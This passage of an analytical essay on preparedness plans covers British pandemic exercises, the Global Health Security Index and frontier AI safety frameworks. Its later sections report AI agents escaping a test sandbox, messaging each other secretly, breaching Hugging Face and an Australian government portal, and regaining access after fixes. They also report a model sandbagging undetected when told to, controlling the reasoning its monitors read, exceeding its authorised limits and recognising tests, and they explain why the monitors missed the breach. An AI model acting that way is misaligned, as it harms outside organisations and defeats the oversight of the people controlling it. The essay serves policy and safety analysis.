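| Managing a large number of deaths | Officials finished some of it |
| Extra capacity in health and social care | Unfinished |
| A review of the 2011 pandemic strategy | Unfinished |

In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The ministers' committee did not meet after February 2017. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring, because he took it to mean that "essentially everything was in hand". By then the board was reassuring the minister in the way a symbolic plan reassures its audience.

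Officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the board had missed its deadline before the most intense preparations began, and a senior official was already warning about a lack of resources in August 2017. Two ministers argued that the preparations also helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Their argument has some merit, as the Inquiry heard that Yellowhammer improved stocks of critical medicines and officials' understanding of supply chains.

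Britain might still have handled Covid-19 badly even if officials had acted on all 22 lessons from Cygnus. Eriksson (2010), in *Preparing for Preparedness*, her thesis on Swedish local authorities, warns against judging plans in hindsight, and the warning applies here. More capacity in social care would very likely have saved lives in the spring of 2020, when hospitals discharged around 25,000 patients into care homes within a month, many without a test. But the Cygnus scenario began with the virus already everywhere, so nobody practised stopping a virus before it spread.

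Exercise Alice came much nearer to the problem. In February 2016 its participants discussed an outbreak in England of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before and talked about isolating patients in hotels. The exercise ended with twelve actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for allocating the actions but allocated none. Officials partly carried out some of them but never wrote the briefing paper. The association that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

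After the real outbreak, South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation wards, so in January 2020 it could find and isolate cases quickly, while Britain had to build mass testing from scratch. The main difference was what each government did afterwards, although a real outbreak is also better than a discussion exercise at persuading a finance ministry to fund preparations.

### What became of the 2011 influenza strategy

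Cygnus was based on the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* of 2011, the country's only pandemic strategy. The strategy planned for an illness that caused symptoms in half the population and killed 2.5 per cent of those with symptoms, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It described containing a new virus as almost impossible, so it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks, and it favoured advice over legal restrictions. It did not discuss suppressing the virus.

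The strategy promised only to handle several hundred thousand deaths in an orderly way, not to control a pandemic, and Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready to do even that. Clarke's idea fits better with how officials extended the strategy. They treated flu plans as adaptable to other respiratory diseases, summed up in the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything". This apparent affinity had some basis, because flu and Covid-19 patients both need beds, oxygen and staff. But the flu plans did not cover tracing contacts and isolating cases, which was where Britain most needed help. Health officials did both for rare dangerous infections such as MERS, but only on a small scale, and nobody had joined this work to the plans for pandemics.

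In March 2020 the government dropped the strategy and ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that no guidelines existed for when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve. The Inquiry's chair said in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that nobody had ever properly tested the strategy and that the government had neither applied nor adapted it. Nine years of exercises had tested how well people could carry out parts of the strategy, but not whether it was the right one.

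Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies team from 2016 to 2020, defended the narrow focus. She said that nobody can plan for everything and that her team lacked the capacity for many scenarios. The Inquiry answered, persuasively, that another coronavirus was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and that one further scenario would have been enough to expose the gap.

### Scoring countries: the Global Health Security Index

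In October 2019, about two months before doctors identified Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. With the Economist Intelligence Unit, they used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. Each country's score was a weighted average of its answers, from 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while the average country scored about 40. Britain scored highest of all the countries for rapid response.

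The World Health Organization estimates that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 930,000 more deaths than normal, or roughly 2,800 per million people, and Britain had about 149,000 more, or roughly 2,200 per million. New Zealand, in 35th place, had fewer deaths than normal.

Averaging explains part of the discrepancy, because it lets the strong parts of a response make up for a missing one. If a country scores 95 on five capacities and 10 on the sixth, its average is 81, but multiplying the scores, as for steps that must all succeed, gives about 8 per cent. The United States came first overall although it ranked 175th for access to healthcare.

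The ranking also relies on public information, which lets a researcher confirm that a government has a pandemic plan but not that the plan suits the next virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry points out that anyone reassured by the ranking should have asked what Britain was prepared for. The answer would have been that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

Several early studies found that higher-scoring countries did no better against Covid-19, or even reported more deaths. That comparison is unfair to them in two ways. Countries with good laboratories and registries count more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, in whom the virus was far more dangerous. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

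| | High-scoring, older country | Low-scoring, younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of deaths that officials count | 90% | 10% |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,111 | 1,000 |
| Deaths to expect from the age of the population | 1,500 | 500 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.74 | 2.0 |

On reported deaths the younger country did ten times better. After both corrections, the older one did nearly three times better.

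In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues made corrections of this kind for 183 countries, using estimates of all excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality for their age structure. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which isn't a reason to dismiss the result. However, the result did not hold when they used other estimates of excess deaths, including the World Health Organization's, which rely more on the deaths that countries reported. A large study in *The Lancet* in 2022, which also adjusted for age and under-reporting, found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

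The index probably captures a real difference between countries with working laboratories and countries without them. It is much less useful for comparing rich countries, and it can't establish whether a particular plan would work. According to Infobae's *The Lancet analizó la respuesta al COVID en 20 países* (2026), a commission set up by *The Lancet* and the National University of Singapore has since argued for judging preparedness by what happens when services and families come under pressure, and not only by stockpiles and protocols. For example, a household living in one crowded room can't isolate a patient, even if its country scores well.

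### Exercise Pegasus and the signs of a symbolic exercise

Openly rigged exercises, such as one in which a sunk fleet is refloated, are less common than honest ones whose findings are recorded and then ignored. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that British reports had become "an end in themselves". An outsider can often see this from the record. Nobody is named as responsible for the actions, as after Exercise Alice, or the body in charge stops meeting, as after Exercise Cygnus. The clearest sign is that the same findings recur, as those on testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity did in British exercises between 2003 and 2016.

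The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six. The next exercise was Pegasus, in autumn 2025, which involved every government department and thousands of participants. The government called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 16th September 2025*, 2025). Cygnus was also large, so Pegasus's size is weak evidence that it was a useful test.

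Pegasus was better designed than Cygnus. The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of using flu, and they began with the virus's emergence and an attempt at containment, stages that Cygnus had skipped. But the government announced the three main dates (18 September, 9 October and 30 October) in advance, so Pegasus could not test how officials would cope with a surprise. Marsh's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a paper for the board of NHS England, reported beforehand that the pandemic response plan was still in development, so officials were testing a draft. That is a sensible time to find faults, but the finished plan will need testing too.

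Pegasus showed that decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance needed to be clearer, particularly for local organisations. This early finding was published in March 2026 alongside the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 document. Previous exercises had revealed similar problems. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported such complaints from 17 local resilience forums after Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus, and Cygnus had shown in 2016 that departments were planning separately. Pegasus may have shown how serious the confusion was, but the government could already have learned of it from Solaris and Cygnus.

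The UK government (2026) shows signs of following up. It has committed around £1 billion to health protection over the current spending period and promises response plans for all five main routes by which diseases spread. It states that the strategy is not a pandemic response plan, and it sets a 2030 deadline for building the capabilities.

The full report is late by the Inquiry's standard. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, so the report would have been due in early February 2026 and the action plan in early May. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer, and the government now promises the report for winter 2026. The delay is much shorter if counted from the final phase, but local planners will still have waited a year for detailed findings about the opening weeks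 of an outbreak. If the report names an owner and a deadline for each action, anyone can check progress before the next exercise, which the Inquiry's timetable would put no later than 2028.

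## Company plans for AI models that cross a danger threshold

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written plans for what to do if a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. These plans are usually called frontier safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had reached the top danger level for cyberattacks in its framework, so at least one company now faces the situation its plan was written for.

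### The parts of a framework

A company's framework has four parts. The first is a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous. The second is a set of tests for whether a model can do it. The third is the safeguards the company must have ready if it can, such as software that blocks dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The fourth is a halting condition, which specifies what the company will stop doing if the safeguards aren't ready.

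In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed that companies write plans for models that cross a danger threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such plans, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve plans had measures against misuse of a released model, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had a condition for halting development. One of those eight was from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the company dropped its pledge to halt development two months later.

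At first, publishing a framework earned a company little more than a good reputation. California now requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. OpenAI meets this requirement with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps only partly with the better-known framework in which it promised to halt development. Anyone who wants to know which promises the state could enforce has to read both. Because each company chooses what to promise, a developer that breaks a strict promise is in more legal danger than one that keeps a weak promise.

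The frameworks resemble each other partly because the companies draw on each other's work. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic for the model it followed in its two main internal reports, and Meta for some of its criteria for choosing risks. Agreement among the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are in the right place.

### Who decides, and who can waive the rule

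OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to make a known threat. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no people. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

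OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model rated Critical, the rule also covers development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before any customer uses it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, since February 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Test scores above a set mark, then expert judgement | The company's assessment in its Risk Reports | Tests for "Critical Capability Levels" |
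| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The company, with some outside review | A corporate governance body |
| If safeguards are missing | No release at High, no further development at Critical | No firm promise to pause alone | No general release, and development may go on hold |
| Who can relax the rule | The chief executive, within limits if a rival is less careful | The company, with an appendix on competitors | The governance body |

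At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, which was unclear in the Prince William Sound oil spill. However, the person who can accept the risk also answers for the launch date and revenue.

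Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company asks whether a model could help people with low to medium resources do more harm at severe scale than they could without AI. METR lists cyberattacks and manipulation among DeepMind's other categories.

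OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Two companies bound by the last condition could not drive each other's safeguards down, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company had no safeguards, that condition would still let both reduce theirs to almost none.

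### Turning a threshold into a test score

Companies describe danger thresholds in words, which someone then has to turn into test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model that reached Critical, shows how much judgement this takes. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological threats, on points that people usually learn only by doing the work. The warning mark is 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had declined to answer some questions fully. OpenAI made the cautious choice to count those as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent. The treatment of about sixteen questions therefore determined whether the model scored above the warning mark. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry.

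None of the tests in that category measures chemical ability. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators of both biological and chemical ability, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. This is an apparent affinity of the kind Clarke described, but a mild one, because much laboratory troubleshooting is the same in both fields.

OpenAI set its thresholds for the Critical level in biology after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. An earlier test asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target, without telling them how many would. OpenAI retired that test after finding that some models had worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

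The first cyber test had a similar fault. Astra scored 100 per cent at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but in one case it failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, with staff supervising but not giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections in 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to do so on the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

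The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, but it designated the model Critical anyway.

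### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company said its system of safety levels would require it to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic had removed the second undertaking by March 2025 but kept the promise to pause. Without money set aside, a company with large chip bills and impatient investors would find it hard to stop for long, so the pledge to pause was becoming more symbolic even before Anthropic withdrew it.

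The thresholds affected a model release in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help people with basic training make weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections that it had been preparing. It did not have to pause, because these protections were ready in time.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for the company's own work, and Risk Reports that outside reviewers may examine. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the change was based on two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more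 transparent.

The main reason, given in the headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that stopping alone is pointless while everyone else carries on. This is a good argument for some dangers. If three companies are about to sell models that could help a terrorist and one of them stops, the terrorist can use another company's model. The argument is poor for the risk that a company's own model does damage from inside its data centre, or that thieves steal the weights, because a pause would reduce those risks whatever competitors did. It also leaves out the effect of one company's promise on the others. Several adopted halting conditions after Anthropic had shown that a company could publish one and stay in business.

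Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. In the LessWrong debate *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, so making it depend on rivals was a massive change. This slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 versions already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that was an exception to a rule that otherwise held. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and that saying so now was better than silently breaking the promise later.

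I think the last point is right. Anthropic has come close to the kind of admission that Clarke thought no oil executive could make in public. A reader of the new policy is less likely to believe in a brake that may not exist. But outsiders have lost a line they could have seen Anthropic cross.

Two months later, on 29 April, Anthropic published version 3.2, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. None of these powers lets the trust stop a model. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the old policy the public could ask whether a model had crossed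 a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place, but now it has to judge a long argument that mostly concerns matters only Anthropic can check.

### OpenAI's Astra reaches the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

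The 2025 framework had set out what was supposed to happen at this level.

| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, and on 1 September it applied the 2025 definition |
| At Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard | From 7 August it paused the Astra work that did not meet new controls, and let the rest continue |
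| A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development | It added isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of all its actions |
| The advisory group recommends and the leadership decides | They did so, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company's largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and it restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated the model Critical and declared the safeguards good enough. OpenAI began the release on 3 September but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

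Read literally, OpenAI probably kept its commitment. The duty to halt applied to a model that had reached Critical, and for 25 days it was only possible that Astra had. For a model that the company expected to reach Critical, the framework required extra safeguards, which OpenAI added. By the time of the designation, OpenAI had specified the safeguards, so the duty to halt never took effect.

That reading exposes a weakness in the rule, because the company decides when a model counts as Critical and can put off the decision until the safeguards are ready. In biology, when OpenAI is unsure whether a model has reached the High level, it usually treats the model as if it had. If it had likewise treated Astra as Critical on 7 August, it should have stopped all further development until it had worked out a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and its examples of safeguards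 were all for the High level.

The pauses were nonetheless real. OpenAI says the work greatly burdened and delayed its research, and that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A purely symbolic plan would not have been so burdensome. However, the engineers were designing much of the safeguard after the danger had probably arrived, just as BP's engineers built oil-capture equipment during the spill.

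The threshold was only one reason for the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes both to Astra and to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI ties the two-week pause specifically to that breach. Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did not have that rating. Because the plan's strictest rules begin at Critical, it gave little protection against an accident below that level.

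### How fast the new safeguards work

The best part of OpenAI's response is a procedure that isn't in the 2025 framework. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't have to wait for the chief executive. In the invented plan for halting a training run, giving the engineer on duty the authority to halt it helped more than any other change.

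OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the software detecting a problem, so a model might have about an hour before anyone stopped it. The company could hold unannounced drills to show whether its staff meet these targets, but in 2025 it reduced the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts are useful, but they don't show whether an employee paged in the middle of the night would stop an expensive run.

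OpenAI relies on several layers of protection against misuse by customers. Astra by itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber prompts that attacking software had written to get round the training of earlier models, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately hard, so ordinary users would succeed less often, though attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often. An attacker with an 8.5 per cent chance on each of ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time. If a second layer caught nine out of ten of those successes, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, but at least one of a hundred would succeed about 57 per cent of the time. This is why OpenAI also bans accounts and limits who can use the strongest version.

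The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the software that screens its answers, to make it less likely that one trick defeats both. Four outside organisations looked for ways round the full set of protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some, which it then addressed.

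### After Astra

In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had claimed that respect for such limits was one of the main improvements in GPT-6 Astra.

The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, since its own tests led it to give up a planned launch. It also suggests that the framework is running out of levels. Critical is the highest, so once a model has reached it in cybersecurity, a stronger successor has no further threshold to cross. The company then has to rely on how the model behaves, and for that the framework describes possible safeguards but has no comparable scale. OpenAI was right when it announced in August that it needed an approach extending beyond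 the current framework.

OpenAI's models have not yet reached the Critical level in biology. The company has begun to draw up four scenarios and a list of safeguards it might use. If a model crossed that threshold tomorrow, OpenAI's plan would mainly be a promise to halt development.

### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers disaster the most likely result of building AI far more capable than people, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They reviewed older documents, including OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, but their central argument doesn't depend on the details of those versions.

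They hold that a company managing a catastrophic risk should estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the benefit. That requires knowing how likely the company is to miss a danger altogether, how likely its tests are to miss a model that has become dangerous, how likely its safeguards are to fall short, and how much risk remains after everything it can do. No company had given numbers for these or stated what level of risk it would accept. The three compare the situation to crossing a minefield, where the frameworks mostly help people avoid mines they can detect and make almost no allowance for the others.

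Collman and colleagues show this by inserting words into the companies' sentences. They add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that a standard was appropriate for its models, and "we assess to" to Google DeepMind's description of models that pose severe risks. Without those words, a test result reads like a fact about the model. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

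OpenAI has since accepted part of this. Its 2025 framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and lists deliberate underperformance in tests, known as sandbagging, as a research topic. When OpenAI's staff instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed, it managed to do so under their monitoring. They also found it better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. They have not reported Astra underperforming of its own accord in an evaluation, and in most tests it stayed within its limits better than earlier models. But a framework depends on test scores to trigger its other measures, so if a future model could hide an ability, the company would not know that the model had crossed the threshold.

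Astra's case partly answers the four questions. OpenAI had anticipated the danger, since its framework already covered cybersecurity in 2023. It detected, or at least suspected, the ability before release. It says the safeguards are sufficient, but nobody outside the company knows what risk remains, because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. A critic of the 2025 text complained at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

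Companies asked for numbers face the same difficulty as in the invented plan for halting a training run, because they have no record from which to calculate them. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess is better than no number because people can criticise and improve it. A range would help here too. If OpenAI published one for the chance that an attacker gets past Astra's safeguards within a year, and the actual attacks fell outside it, people would learn something about OpenAI's judgement before a more dangerous model arrived.

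Their case is stronger on risks that companies leave out because they are hard to define. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. It also said that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework the same year, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation as a category. They can't all be right, and the differences show how much the list of dangers depends on who writes it.

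### When a company should be allowed to change its rules

The companies answer that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write thresholds that would last. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and reviews it at least once a year. The record partly supports this answer, because a company that could never change its tests would have to keep using flawed ones. In one system card, OpenAI retired tests that had become too easy, one that leaked its answer, and one whose scores depended on another model's predictions instead of laboratory results.

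Evidence about tests is separate from a change in what the company will do about the results. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned much about how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a line. The main objection to pausing alone, that rivals would carry on, was already known in 2023. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic would have to give up more to keep its promise.

The timing of a revision is also informative. Alyeska's planners could have improved their plan in any of the twelve years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. OpenAI had sixteen months between its 2025 framework and Astra to write a Critical standard for cybersecurity, and it expected to do so before it needed one. It may have been surprised by how quickly the model improved, but the plan was meant to handle such surprises. A company could let itself correct its tests at any time but apply changes to the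 consequences of crossing a threshold only from the next model onwards. It would then have to decide how much a pause was worth before it knew which product the pause would delay.

### Safety cases

OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce them. Google DeepMind already requires one before the general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, and OpenAI's internal Safeguards Reports are similar.

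A safety case is attractive because it changes what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under a threshold, a company may release a model unless its tests reveal a danger, so it may release a dangerous model if the tests miss the danger. A safety case requires the company to show that the model is safe before releasing it, so a gap in the evidence delays the release. This answers part of the MIRI objection, because the company has to account for what it failed to find.

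Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. The contractor had left about two-fifths of the hazards unresolved. A careful reading would have revealed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, but the Ministry of Defence, the contractor and the independent adviser all let the document through.

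In some ways it is harder for an AI company to write a good safety case than for an aircraft maker. Engineers understood how the Nimrod aircraft's fuel pipes worked, and the aircraft could not behave differently during an inspection. OpenAI's model Astra sometimes shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this difficulty on 9 September, when it amended Astra's system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

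Outsiders can judge whether a safety case has any force by asking who can reject it and whether that person ever has. OpenAI keeps the full safety case for Astra in an internal report and has published a summary that omits details that would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government inspector with a security clearance. At present, the people who wrote the case work for the people who accepted it. A reviewer not appointed by OpenAI who could delay a release would have a reason to look for the two-fifths of the hazards that someone left open.

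## Plans for responding to an AI incident

Companies use thresholds and safety cases to keep a dangerous model from doing harm. An incident plan sets out how people will notice when these fail, stop the system, warn whoever it has affected and decide when to start again. In the summer of 2026 several companies needed such plans because their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

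### Plans that existed by June 2026

OpenAI already had what it calls an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a more general framework, *AI Incident Response*. It builds on standard American guidance for responding to computer break-ins, and covers how a model's provider and its customers divide the work, how to train a response team and how to communicate with regulators.

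Federal officials had also rehearsed with the industry. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a June 2024 exercise that simulated a cyberattack on an important AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack. They were probably right, but the exercise treated the AI system as the target, and two years later an AI system carried out the attack.

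The government's planning had barely started. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for agencies to add AI to their existing guidance on incident response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, held a workshop on this on 14 May 2026. In their slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) described their task there as "sketching the problem space". NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), were still defining the terms in their title. Two days before the workshop, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent had left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI had not allowed the agents to communicate.

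### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Information about the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
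|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed |
| 18 June | Gained access to Australia's Medicare portal | Nothing yet |
| 27 June | Moved through OpenAI's network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | The security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
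| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | Nothing yet |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Were still inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI computer cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
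| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and announced it |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarted a large training run |
| 10 September | | OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal |
| 20 September | One agent got round internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot | OpenAI began checking its fixes |
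| 25 September | | OpenAI said it had paused most work with its most capable models that involved tools |

Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

### Which step failed

Events at OpenAI over the summer provide a real record for each of the five steps, from detection to confirmation, in the invented plan for halting a training run.

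Detection worked better than the outcome suggests. People noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, and software flagged it on 27 June. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. But it had not connected them to these tests, so, like Alyeska's barge, they were not where they were needed.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They may still miss a different kind of attack.

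Reporting failed in the incident of 5 July. One team had seen the message board weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled the incident did not know about it or understand what communication among the agents meant, so they removed exposed credentials and repaired the service. If they had known, they might have asked whether the tests should continue.

The decision of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, was probably the most damaging. On-call staff traced the alert to agents using the message board and concluded that the test did not need to stop. Their judgement is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which strange activity is normal and an escape looks much like ordinary test activity.

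OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the July alert, so a better off switch would have helped little. OpenAI had more trouble confirming that the problem was fixed, and failed twice. The agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. Then, on 19 July, a different model in a separate test found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights.

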